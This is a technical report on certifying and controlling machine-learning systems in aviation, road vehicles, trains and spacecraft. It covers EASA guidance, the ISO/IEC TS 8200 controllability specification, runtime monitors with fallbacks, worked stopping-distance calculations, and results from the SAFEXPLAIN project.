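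Judging reviews, mazes and meals is very different from flying an approach in gusty wind, and the participants were not pilots. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) studied professional pilots in a simulator, but it examined automated aids in general, not explanations. Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. Because none of these studies tested explanations with pilots, an applicant should test the landing aid with pilots in a simulator, include some approaches where the outline is wrong, and count how many pilots follow it with and without the explanations. Asking pilots afterwards whether they checked would not be reliable, since some pilots in the 1998 study remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there.

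### Proposals and binding rules

None of the objectives above is binding law. EASA published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* in March 2024 as guidance and states that following it does not guarantee approval. But the agency can bring parts of it into an individual certification project through a document called a certification review item, so an applicant seeking approval for a landing aid may have to deal with the objectives before they become general rules.

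Existing rules still apply to the aircraft and its equipment, but they were not written for trained models. *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's consultation site, says that European certification specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate for machine learning. A special condition adds requirements where the normal ones do not suit a new design. This one is British and does not bind EASA.

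EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. The main documents differ in status:

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on aviation safety | 2018 | Binding |
| *Concept Paper*, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposal |
| *Concept Paper*, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance |
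| Second proposed amendment | Announced for 2026 | Planned proposal |

NPA 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA presents as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation. Bailey's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) explains that a second proposal is to apply the general framework in NPA 2025-07 to the regulations for individual areas of aviation. Most of the effect on a landing aid would come at that stage. EASA's overview for a September 2026 conference (EASA, 2026) lists NPA 2025-07 among the agency's recent work but does not list a second proposal.

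Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. According to EASA (2026), the draft also covers advanced automation, where the user may be far away or not involved during the operation. Comments were due by 12 August 2026. If a landing aid eventually lands the aircraft unsupervised, no pilot will be there to receive an explanation. Developers and investigators would still need explanations, which Issue 02 already calls for at every level of automation.

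The aviation industry is preparing its own standard in a joint working group of two standards bodies, SAE International (which numbers it ARP6983) and EUROCAE (ED-324). In Issue 02, EASA expected to use this standard, then still in preparation, to refine the guidance on data quality. An industry standard is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it, although EASA often accepts compliance with one as a way to meet its rules. Until final specifications exist, an applicant has to agree with EASA which edition of each document applies and record the agreement alongside the project's requirements, because the objectives and their numbering may change.

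## An international specification for taking control of an AI system

A pilot who sees "Runway guidance lost" can look out of the windscreen and abandon the landing, because the pilot already has the controls. Many edge AI systems have nobody on board who can do this, so their designers have to decide who or what can take over, how, and how quickly. ISO and IEC published a technical specification on this subject in April 2024. Its main ideas are easier to follow with some control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with measuring and steering systems that change over time.

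### Two tests from control theory

Control engineers describe a system by its state, a list of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, determines what the system does next. The standard linear model for a system that changes in regular time steps is

*x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*)

Here *x* is the state, *u* is the input that someone can apply, and *y* is the measurement. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes by itself, *B* how the input changes it, and *C* how the measurement depends on it. If the state has *n* numbers, the system is observable when

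rank [*C*; *CA*; …; *CA*ⁿ⁻¹] = *n*

and controllable when

rank [*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] = *n*

Semicolons separate rows, and commas separate columns. The rank is the largest number of rows (or columns) you can choose so that none is a combination of the others.

Take a vehicle on a straight road, with position and velocity as its state and a time step of one second. Each second, the position grows by the velocity and the velocity stays the same, so *A* = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. The results depend on what the engineer can measure and change:

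| Choice | Test matrix | Rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure position: *C* = [1, 0] | [[1, 0], [1, 1]] | 2 | Observable |
| Measure velocity: *C* = [0, 1] | [[0, 1], [0, 1]] | 1 | Not observable |
| Change velocity: *B* = [0; 1] | [[0, 1], [1, 1]] | 2 | Controllable |
| Shift position only: *B* = [1; 0] | [[1, 1], [0, 0]] | 1 | Not controllable |

The vehicle's velocity can be calculated from measurements of its position. If the vehicle is at 30 metres and a second later at 50, its velocity was 20 metres a second. Velocity measurements alone are not enough to determine position, because a vehicle that started at 30 metres and one that started at 300 can produce the same readings indefinitely.

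An input that changes velocity can also set the position, although this takes two steps. To bring a vehicle moving at 20 metres a second to rest 30 metres further on, the driver reduces its velocity by 10 metres a second in each step. An input that only shifts position could move the vehicle further along the road but could never stop it, because its speed would stay the same.

The tests do not include practical limits. Stopping the same vehicle after only 5 metres requires a first velocity change of −35 metres a second, so the vehicle overshoots and then reverses at 15 metres a second. This still passes the controllability test, which sets no limit on the input. The observability test similarly leaves out measurement errors. If each position reading can be wrong by 1 metre, the calculated velocity can be wrong by 2 metres a second.

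The controllability test contains *A* and *B* but not *C*, so adding information through *C* with a better sensor doesn't change the result. Engineers can't normally apply these rank tests to a whole edge AI system because neural networks are not linear. Researchers have, however, built observers that estimate quantities from values inside robot control networks. The distinction between seeing a state and being able to change it applies to any system.

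### From matrices to an AI system

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is a voluntary 34-page specification for any organisation that develops or uses AI systems. The original project proposal gave "lack of full explanation" as an example of a characteristic that makes an AI system's behaviour uncertain and control necessary. The published text similarly recommends controllability for techniques that cannot provide full explainability or verifiable behaviour.

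ISO/IEC defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in the functioning of an AI system. The controller is an authorised human or another external agent, such as separate software. The system has to represent its states to the controller well enough for control, and it has to accept and execute instructions that change its state. These two conditions correspond roughly to *C* and *B*, but ISO/IEC counts observation as part of controllability, while control theory tests observability and controllability separately.

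A driverless delivery van can illustrate the main terms:

| Term | Meaning in TS 8200 | Example in the van |
|---|---|---|
| System state | A stage or phase of operation | Driving, braking or parked |
| State transition | A change from one state to another or to the same one | From driving to braking |
| Control point | A part of the interface where a controller can apply a control | A stop switch, or the receiver for remote commands |
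| Span of control | The control points that serve a specific purpose | Brakes and hazard lights for an emergency stop |
| Transfer of control | A change of controller | A remote operator takes over from the van's software |
| Cost of control | The resources spent and the effects on the surroundings | Lost time, and a queue behind the stopped van |

The van's network computes with millions of changing numbers, and ISO/IEC suggests mapping such continuous values to a small set of discrete states. Each state should mean something for the system's task, last long enough to be tested, be observable to qualified people through means such as logs, and be reachable through defined operations. "Braking" easily meets these conditions, but "about to misread a road sign" does not, because no defined operation produces it and no log entry records it. ISO/IEC acknowledges that a deep-learning system can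 always have unidentified states because developers cannot determine all its outputs in advance.

ISO/IEC counts uncertain states as unsafe. If the van's software cannot determine whether its camera is working, the designer should treat the van as unsafe even though nothing has gone wrong yet. An unsafe state is also different from a failure. In ISO/IEC's example, a credit-scoring system that wrongly blocks a loan has failed but has not necessarily entered an unsafe state. Conversely, a van that follows its route exactly as specified can be unsafe if the specification overlooked a flooded road.

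A transition can start with an external command, a condition that the system itself checks, or an event that forces it. If a transition fails, ISO/IEC allows the system to return to its original state and then either retry or stay there. That may be acceptable for a system that handles loan applications, but if the van fails to change from driving to braking, returning to the driving state is dangerous. The designer therefore needs another way to stop the van, such as a separate brake circuit.

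Transferring control does not itself apply any control. When the remote operator takes over the brakes, the van keeps its speed until the operator uses them. ISO/IEC also warns that both sides may face uncertainty during the transfer. The operator may not know whether the van received the request, and the van's software may be unable to detect whether the operator is looking at the screen. Confirmation from each side reduces the risk that each leaves the brakes to the other, but it takes time. ISO/IEC covers the costs of control and the costs of transfer in separate clauses, and says a transfer should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity.

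If the radio link fails, the van may enter what ISO/IEC calls an out of control state, in which a system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. A remote stop button would not work in that state, so the van also needs a local rule, such as braking by itself after half a second without a signal.

For verification and validation, the specification distinguishes functional from non-functional tests, includes retrospective validation and provides example documents. A functional test of the van could check that every stop command stops it. A non-functional test could measure how long this takes with a weak radio signal and a busy processor. For retrospective validation, the operator could review a year of real stops for any that the designers had not expected.

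The introduction and definitions changed little between the last draft, which ISO/IEC prepared in December 2023, and the 2024 edition. However, the draft described controllability as supporting safety "for users", and the published edition extends this to "users and other persons". This matters for vehicles because it would include pedestrians.

### The automotive meaning of controllability

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, defines controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm through timely reactions of the people involved, possibly with support from external measures. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a glossary of automated driving, explains that these people can be the driver, passengers or people near the vehicle. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of a pedestrian who jumps out of the way.

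Engineers rate this automotive controllability from C0 to C3, where C3 is the worst. They also rate severity, from S0 for no injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal ones, and exposure, the likelihood of being in a situation where the fault could cause injury, from E0 to E4. These three ratings together determine how strict the safety requirements must be, up to level D. If a faulty steering motor pulls gently to the left but most drivers can hold the wheel straight, the automotive controllability is good, even though nobody can command the motor to do anything.

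A slow delivery robot without a stop button might also score well, because pedestrians can step aside, but it would fail ISO/IEC's second condition. The driverless van could have an excellent remote stop and still get the worst automotive rating for a sudden steering fault, since nobody inside can react. According to *Controllability and Driving Automation*, a paper from SAE International, engineers without a human to intervene must either assume that the event is uncontrollable, which leads to very strict requirements, or classify the risk another way and depart from the standard. A safety case for the van should therefore state which meaning of controllability each claim uses.

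### Monitor, switch and fallback

TS 8200 does not specify whether the controller is a person, and in runtime assurance it is a machine. The van's network chooses the steering and speed, a runtime monitor checks whether the van is still safe, and a switch hands control to a fallback when it is not. *GURU* (2026) traces this pattern to the Simplex architecture that Sha described in 2001, in which the switch acts whenever the system approaches the edge of its safe range. The switch has to act before the system reaches that edge, while the fallback can still recover. The research project SAFEXPLAIN has built monitors for trains, cars and spacecraft.

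The pattern does not require anyone to understand the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the pattern's purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority, not making it fully verifiable. For example, if a radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and a few lines of ordinary code decide when to brake, engineers can check those lines thoroughly even if the network remains opaque.

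Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, consider the evidence for runtime assurance in aviation compelling, but they see difficulties when the supervised function is a neural network. Aviation grades the rigour of development from A, the highest, to E. If the monitor, switch and fallback have to meet level A, current practice sets three conditions:

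- The network itself has to meet at least level C.
- The monitor has to detect every failure condition of the network correctly, under all operating conditions.
- No failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

Fenn and colleagues think that isolating the components could satisfy the last condition, but they doubt that a neural network can satisfy the other two. Many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves trained models, so they may share the weaknesses of the network they are supposed to check. Using a different sensor for the monitor can help. Low sun that blinds the van's camera would also blind a monitor that uses the same pictures, but would hardly affect a radar. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the pattern to perception and lets the learned and safety components work together more closely.

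A monitor can also intervene too often. If the van's monitor checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, the van will brake unnecessarily about every 2.8 hours. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) makes the same point about a monitor with learned fuzzy rules, which work with degrees instead of sharp limits. The monitor's rules also explain when perception becomes unreliable, but each unnecessary intervention makes the perception system less available.

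The fallback needs to be designed as carefully as the monitor, since stopping in the lane is reasonable on a quiet street but dangerous in a tunnel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most runtime checks cover immediate dangers such as collisions. A command can pass all of these checks and still leave the vehicle unable to complete its route, for instance because it has too little of its journey budget left.

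### A time budget at 20 metres a second

Suppose the van is travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour) when a stationary obstacle becomes detectable 70 metres ahead. The distance it needs to stop is

*d* = *v* × (*t*detection + *t*explanation + *t*decision + *t*brakes) + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is the speed, *a* is the deceleration, and *t*brakes is the delay before the brakes take effect. With *a* = 6 metres per second squared on a dry road, braking alone takes 33.3 metres. Every second of delay adds another 20. All the delays in the table are assumptions for illustration, in seconds:

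| Who or what brakes | Detection | Explanation | Decision | Brakes | Total delay | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fallback | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 42 m |
| Safety driver who hears a familiar tone | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 61 m |
| Safety driver who reads a sentence | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 93 m |
| Remote operator who studies a heat map | 0.2 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 143 m |

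The automatic fallback stops the van 28 metres before the obstacle, and the driver who hears the tone stops it 9 metres before. The driver who reads the sentence hits the obstacle at about 17 metres a second. With the remote operator, the van reaches the obstacle after 3.5 seconds, half a second before the operator finishes reading the heat map.

Rearranging the formula gives the time available for an explanation:

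*t*explanation ≤ (*D* − *v*²/(2*a*)) / *v* − (*t*detection + *t*decision + *t*brakes)

Here *D* is the distance at which the obstacle becomes detectable. For the safety driver, the limit is 1.83 − 1.4 = 0.43 seconds. This might be enough to take in a simple symbol, but not to read a sentence. An explanation that takes longer comes too late to help the driver avoid this obstacle, however faithful it is. The occlusion map from the factory camera took 3.9 seconds to compute, and the van would travel 78 metres in that time.

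If the obstacle were detectable at 150 metres, the limit would rise to 4.4 seconds and the driver could read the sentence in time. On a wet road with half the deceleration, braking alone takes 67 of the 70 metres, and the van hits the obstacle at about 6 metres a second even with the automatic fallback. Reducing the speed to 19 metres a second would prevent that collision. The limits on speed and visibility in the van's operational design domain therefore improve safety more here than any explanation does.

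The van should brake first and compute an explanation afterwards, just as the factory's air jet fires before the camera computes a heat map. Once the van has stopped, the operator has to decide whether to let it continue, and can wait four seconds for a heat map. Explanations can also help with slower decisions, such as whether a van with a dirty lens should make its next trip.

### Seeing a problem and being able to stop it

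Interpretability and explanations can improve observability, because they help people see what state a system is in. Records help investigators diagnose a problem later. None of these gives an operator a way to intervene. For example, an operator who understands that a van has mistaken a lorry for open sky still needs a brake, a connection to it and enough time to use it.

The nurse in the opening example could already change the hospital camera's input by moving, and there was already a lamp to stand under. The message "Too little light on your face" told her which of her available actions would work, but it did not give her any new ones. She stepped under the lamp and got in. If the cause had been an outdated model, an equally clear message would not have got her in.

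The same reasoning applies to the fuzzy rules that monitor a car's perception. A rule such as "fog makes distant cars unreliable" is an explanation when it is displayed on a screen. Engineers can make it part of a means of intervention by connecting it to a switch and a fallback, which carry out the intervention. Interpretability can make this connection easier to design. An engineer who finds the value that represents speed inside a network may be able to build a control that changes it, but then has to test that control like any other.

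ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which EU law requires for high-risk AI systems. A buyer who wants such oversight for the van should specify the explanation and the control separately, because a supplier could meet either requirement and fail the other. For example, the buyer could require that the operator recognise a blocked camera within five seconds, and that the van, travelling at 20 metres a second on a dry road, come to rest within 45 metres of a stop command.

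### What engineers find hard about specifying monitors

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) tested how far this separation holds in practice in an interview study, *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. They interviewed eight people from five companies and two academics with industry experience. The interviewees worked on driving systems, telecommunications, industrial cameras and other devices. The researchers sorted the interviewees' difficulties into 17 challenges in six groups.

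One group concerned the lack of explainability. Four interviewees said they could see only a model's inputs and outputs. When the behaviour was wrong, one of them could not tell whether the error lay in classification, planning or execution. Without access to the model's inner states, they could not work out how it might fail, so they struggled to specify what a monitor should look for.

This finding qualifies the central argument. Explanations do not create a means of intervention, but without some insight into a model, engineers may be unable to specify when intervention should start. How much insight they need depends on the monitor. They need none for a monitor that measures the distance to an obstacle by radar, because the danger can be measured physically, but much more for one that has to judge whether a camera network has overlooked a cyclist.

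The obstacle was sometimes commercial. The interviewee who complained most about the black box added that his company's supplier did not want to reveal the details. Heyn and colleagues therefore recommend avoiding restrictive intellectual property protection. A better explanation method would not help a manufacturer whose contract gives it no access to the values the method needs.

Five interviewees had trouble choosing metrics and limits for a monitor. Confidence scores were a common candidate, but nobody could say which score was high enough or what could still go wrong above it. Heyn and colleagues recommend relating confidence to measured performance first. For the van, engineers could collect every case with a confidence above 0.9 and count the errors separately for daylight, rain and darkness. Heyn and colleagues also warn that if engineers cannot specify the monitor and the training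 data, they cannot trace the safety goals through to the deployed system.

Monitors also use memory and computing time that a car's processor may not have, and the extra work can make the system miss its deadlines. One interviewee suggested running the monitor on a separate device. The same person reported that passing detections through a second check made the system miss more real objects. Another objected that companies were moving all responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when it should rest on both. If the van's network often overlooks cyclists, the monitor has to catch many errors, each within half a second, and it will sometimes fail.

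The study's evidence is limited because the companies' contacts proposed the interview candidates and most of the published quotations about black boxes come from one interviewee. Heyn and colleagues recorded what people found difficult but did not build or compare monitors, so they cannot show that access to inner states leads to better ones. A manufacturer could test this by having two teams each specify a monitor, one with access to the network's internal values and the other with only its inputs and outputs, and running both monitors on the same recorded drives. The better monitor would catch more of the network's dangerous errors early enough for the fallback to stop the van, at the same rate of false alarms.

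## SAFEXPLAIN's safety architecture for trains, cars and spacecraft

The engineers Heyn and colleagues interviewed struggled to specify monitors for models whose internal states they could not see. SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded research project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025, built monitors that check a neural network's inputs, internal states and outputs while it runs on an embedded computer (one built into a larger machine). A separate function uses the results to decide what the train, car or spacecraft does next.

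### Why safety standards and deep learning conflict

Functional safety standards aim to prevent harm from faults in electronic systems. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran et al., 2026) lists a target of one failure in 100 million hours for the strictest automotive level. Testing alone could not confirm this, because it would take about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, without a failure. Such targets apply to random hardware faults. For software, the standards rely mostly on controlled development, in which engineers write down each requirement, implement it in code that others can review, and run tests that the code either passes or fails.

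A neural network fits this process badly. In a train that has to recognise people on the track, no line of code describes what a person looks like, because the network learned that from examples. Testing it produces a success rate, such as 98%, and someone has to decide whether that is enough. *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*, the official project description on CORDIS, calls this a fundamental gap, because safety standards need deterministic software with pass/fail tests, whereas deep learning depends on its data, behaves stochastically and lacks transparency. The word "stochastic" can mislead, since a finished network on fixed hardware will usually give the same answer to the same picture every time. The uncertainty is about how it will handle the next picture.

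Six partners worked on SAFEXPLAIN. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) coordinated the project and contributed the computing platform. The Swedish institute RISE contributed the AI expertise, and the Basque research centre IKERLAN contributed the safety expertise and led the railway case. The companies NavInfo Europe and AIKO led the automotive and space cases, respectively. Exida Development, a functional safety company, supplied tools and internal certification experts.

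The railway case was about driverless trains. AI-on-Demand Platform's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes a system that detects people and obstacles on the track and near the doors and estimates their positions. Fraunhofer's *safe.trAIn*, on a comparable German project for regional railways, gives an expected staff shortage as a reason for wanting such trains. The automotive case involved assisted braking, and the space case involved a spacecraft approaching a satellite.

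### The parts of the architecture

All three cases used the same basic design, which a driverless train can illustrate:

| Part | Task | Example on the train |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded computer | Runs all the software | An NVIDIA Orin, which combines ordinary processor cores with a graphics processor |
| Middleware | Passes data between the parts and starts, stops and watches them | Delivers each picture and notices if one is late |
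| Model | Produces the main output | Finds objects on the track and estimates their distance |
| Diagnostics | Look for faults in sensors and software | Detect a frozen camera |
| Supervisors | Estimate whether the model's output deserves trust | Report that the picture looks unlike the training data |
| Decision function | Combines the output with the supervisors' signals | Chooses between continuing, slowing and stopping |
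| Fallback | Takes over when the output is not to be used | Applies the brakes |

This architecture is a version of the monitor, switch and fallback pattern. The project's main contribution was to make the parts replaceable and fit them to safety standards. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes a small demonstrator, the Core Demo, in which developers can swap the model, supervision and diagnostics blocks. A railway company could keep the decision function and replace only the model, but it would have to test the combination again, because a supervisor tuned to one model's internal values is of little use with another model.

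### How much authority the model has

The project developed several designs, called safety patterns, for models with different amounts of authority. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the project's first 18 months, distinguishes three cases: the model provides additional safety information, it intervenes in managing safety, or it carries out the safety function itself.

In the first case, a driver watches the track and the model adds a warning tone. If the model fails, the driver loses the tone but can still brake. Engineers mainly have to show that the tone doesn't distract the driver and that the model cannot interfere with the brakes.

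In the second, the model can apply the brakes, but conventional equipment also protects the train, and the model cannot override that equipment. A false detection now stops the train unnecessarily, which can injure standing passengers. A missed obstacle is no worse than before the model was installed, as long as nobody has come to rely on the model.

In the third case, nobody is watching, and the train keeps moving as long as the model reports that the track is clear. Supervisors therefore have to check "clear" outputs too, and the evidence for the model has to be much stronger than in the other two cases.

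AIKO's spacecraft used the project's Safety Pattern 2, which AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* describes as a combination of redundancy, diagnostics and supervision. The pattern seems to correspond to the middle case, since insideHPC reports that the model in the space demonstration influenced the spacecraft's decisions but did not determine them alone.

### Explanation methods from data checks to operation

Safety engineers manage a product's development through planned steps and reviews called functional safety management. SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024), an annex to this process, extends the usual V-shaped sequence of specification and testing with the phases that a trained model needs, much as learning assurance does in aviation. A companion library, RISE's *EXPLib*, collects existing explanation methods and shows how developers can use their results as evidence in AI-FSM activities.

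In the train example, developers would first use explainability methods before training the model. A method that groups similar pictures might show that almost all the pictures of people on the track come from one sunny station. The developers could then collect more varied pictures, or accept the gap and restrict where the train runs. During model design, heat maps could show that an early version detects people by the platform edge behind them, so it would fail on open track.

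In testing, explanations help engineers sort errors by likely cause. If the network misses 40 people in a test set, heat maps may show that in 25 of the pictures it responded to a bright signal lamp nearby. Adding training pictures with lamps might help, but the engineers still have to retrain the network and count the errors again. They also have to check that the heat maps are faithful to the deployed model, because compressing the model can change them.

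Once the train is running, the explanation goes to the decision function, which needs a number within a fraction of a second rather than a coloured picture. This number can be calculated from a heat map, for example as the share of the total attribution that lies inside the outline of the detected person. If the share is only 10%, something outside the outline probably caused the detection, and the decision function could treat the detection as doubtful.

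Such a number makes the system more observable, and the fallback uses it to control the train, but it is not an explanation in the sense of giving a person usable reasons. SAFEXPLAIN uses the term more broadly, since it also promises to "explain whether predictions can be trusted". A buyer who reads "explainable" in that broader sense may get an excellent supervisor that produces no message a train dispatcher could understand.

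### The signals that supervisors use

CORDIS lists three reasons to distrust a prediction. The input may differ from the training data, as when a dog appears before a system trained to recognise people. The input may resemble the training data but be of a kind on which the model is unreliable. Or the image may contain too little information, as when one object hides most of another.

DLLib, a software library that SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released at the end of the project, includes several supervisors for these problems. One kind uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a small set of numbers and tries to rebuild the picture from them. Trained only on normal pictures, it rebuilds normal ones well and strange ones badly. A simple anomaly score is the average squared difference between the *n* original pixels *x*ᵢ and the rebuilt ones *r*ᵢ:

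anomaly score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)²

Suppose three pixels on a normal track have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the autoencoder rebuilds them as 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The score is 0.007. If snow turns all three to 0.9 and the autoencoder, which was not trained on snow, produces 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the score is 0.153. A limit of 0.05 would separate the two cases.

The library can apply the same idea to the model's internal values and to its outputs. A picture may look normal and still produce an unusual pattern inside the network, and an output may be implausible, such as a person five metres tall. However, an average over the whole picture can miss small objects. Fog changes every pixel, but a tree trunk 300 metres away covers so few that it barely affects the score.

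Another signal comes from running the model several times on slightly altered copies of a picture. The alterations, such as a little random noise, change the arithmetic but not the correct answer. In *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*, Caro, Brando and Abella (2024) compare the meaning of the results and accept small differences, because two correct runs may put the same obstacle at 296 and 303 metres. Safety engineers have long run critical software two or three times and compared the results bit by bit, but with a camera network this would constantly raise alarms.

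DLLib also contains a lightweight surrogate model that uses selected image features and serves as an alternative to a deep detector. If the surrogate's output differs from the main network's, the decision function can treat the result as less reliable. A surrogate with few features may also be simple enough for an engineer to understand.

### From a threshold to an action

Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), measured the effect of letting supervisors reject an answer. They trained their system on 35,209 photographs of 43 kinds of German road sign and tested it on another 12,630. Before the first model classifies a sign, a second network, called a meta-classifier, estimates the probability that the model will be right. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, set above 0.9, the system uses the model's answer.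 Otherwise it passes the picture to another model with its own meta-classifier, trained on the pictures that earlier stages had rejected. Pictures that all three stages reject go to an outside decision-maker, which would normally trigger a safety measure such as slowing down.

The published counts show how each stage performed:

| Stage | Pictures received | Answers given | Correct | Wrong | Correct share of answers |
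|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,630 | 7,358 | 6,658 | 700 | 90.5% |
| 2 | 5,272 | 1,309 | 1,148 | 161 | 87.7% |
| 3 | 3,963 | 430 | 288 | 142 | 67.0% |
| Whole system | 12,630 | 9,097 | 8,094 | 1,003 | 89.0% |

The whole system classified 64.1% of the pictures correctly and 7.9% wrongly, and refused the other 28.0%. The first model alone would have been right on 62.5% and wrong on 37.5%. The system's main benefit was therefore to replace most of the wrong answers with refusals, which is a large improvement for a train or car with a good fallback.

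The last column shows that a third of the answers accepted by the third meta-classifier were wrong, even though it accepted only answers to which it assigned a probability of more than 90% of being right. This may be because the last stage receives only the hardest pictures, on which its estimates are too optimistic. An engineer who wants 90% reliability therefore has to set each stage's threshold from that stage's measured results on pictures not used in training.

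The comparison also favors the system because the first model is tiny, with hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, while its meta-classifier has a convolutional layer and five further layers, the largest with 256 units. A single network of the meta-classifier's size might have beaten 62.5% easily. Aldomà and colleagues say their method also works with more accurate models, but they do not test any, and they report no running times. A supervisor larger than the model it supervises would add considerably to the load on an edge device.

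### One obstacle on the track

The following example, with illustrative figures, puts these parts together. A driverless train is travelling at 20 metres a second when a fallen tree trunk comes into view 300 metres ahead. Full braking slows the train by 1 metre per second every second, so braking alone takes 200 metres.

| Time | What happens | What the system stores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The camera takes a picture | The picture, its time and the train's speed |
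| 0.1 s | Diagnostics find that the picture arrived on time and the camera works | Results of each check |
| 0.25 s | The model runs on three altered copies. One run finds an object at 303 metres, with confidence 0.55, and two find nothing | All three outputs, the alterations and the fingerprint of the model file |
| 0.28 s | The anomaly score is 0.01, below its limit of 0.05. The confidence is below its threshold of 0.9 | Scores, limits and thresholds |
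| 0.3 s | The decision function cuts the motor power and allows one second for confirmation | The rule that applied and the command |
| 1.3 s | All three runs on a new picture find the trunk, with confidence 0.93. The decision function orders full braking | The new picture and outputs, and the command |
| 2.8 s | The brakes reach full force | Brake pressure and speed |

The train covers 56 metres in the first 2.8 seconds and another 200 while braking, so it stops 44 metres before the trunk.

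A majority vote among the three runs would have missed the trunk at the start, because only one run detected it. Voting works well for random hardware faults, but a single obstacle detection should at least trigger a precaution, since missing a trunk is much worse than losing motor power for a second.

The decision function can wait one second for confirmation only because the trunk came into view early. If mist reduced the distance at which the trunk became visible to 250 metres and the decision function still waited, the train would hit the trunk at about 3.5 metres a second. If it instead ordered full braking at the first doubtful detection, the train would stop 14 metres short. The right threshold depends on visibility, so the decision function needs an estimate of visibility as an input.

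If the train had hit the trunk, an investigator could run the recorded model file on the same picture, as in the landing aid example, to find out whether the model or the decision function was at fault. To reproduce the result exactly, the investigator would also need the random noise that the software added to each copy of the picture, or the seed used to generate it. Without one of these, the replay might miss a trunk that the original run barely detected.

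If its monitor misses an error, the landing aid could lose the pictures of that error. The train has the same problem if all three runs miss the trunk, so it should continuously store recent pictures and keep them after any impact or emergency braking.

### What the demonstrations showed

Most of the evidence from the three case studies consists of demonstrations without measurements:

| Work | What it showed | Figures reported |
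|---|---|---|
| Railway case | A design for detecting people and obstacles, running on the Orin computer | AI-on-Demand Platform and insideHPC give none |
| Automotive case | The software running on the Orin, with assisted braking as its intended use | insideHPC and CORDIS give none |
| Space case | A live simulation in which the diagnostics detected every injected fault | AIKO gives no number of faults, false alarms or delays |
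| Road-sign test, separate from the three cases | Three models with meta-classifiers | 64.1% correct, 7.9% wrong, 28.0% refused |

The space demonstration was the most extensive. AIKO simulated an approach to another satellite in which a network estimated the satellite's position and orientation from greyscale images. The team then added sensor noise, delayed some images and deliberately disturbed the model. According to AIKO, the diagnostics detected each of these anomalies while a safety module kept checking whether docking was still feasible. This shows that the parts work together, but it is weak evidence of the detection rate. Even if the team had injected 20 independent faults, detecting all 20 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. The team also chose the faults, and real ones may be less obvious.

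The evidence for railways is more limited. HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025) announced "toy examples" from all three domains for the Core Demo. insideHPC describes the railway version as finding anomalies in signalling or onboard diagnostics, which is a different task from spotting a person on the track. CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI* lists a deliverable on stubbing, in which developers replace missing equipment with simple software substitutes. Stubs are a normal way to start, but a stubbed brake responds instantly and perfectly, so developers cannot use results from one to confirm a stopping distance.

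Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026), from a separate project, reports a full day of operation with a real train on a test route at the highest grade of automation, which needs no staff on board. The train recognised obstacles such as buffer stops and other trains and consistently stopped at or beyond a preset safety distance of 15 metres. These are large objects in expected places, and a fallen trunk or a child on open track is much harder to detect. Still, SAFEXPLAIN's railway design would need evidence of this kind, with stopping distances measured on a real train.

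### Shared failures and false alarms

A supervisor adds little protection if it fails on the same images as the model. Suppose the model misses 1% of obstacles and the supervisor overlooks 5% of those misses. If these failures were independent, both would miss one obstacle in 2,000. But if half of the model's misses came from glare that also made the supervisor fail, they would both miss about one in 190.

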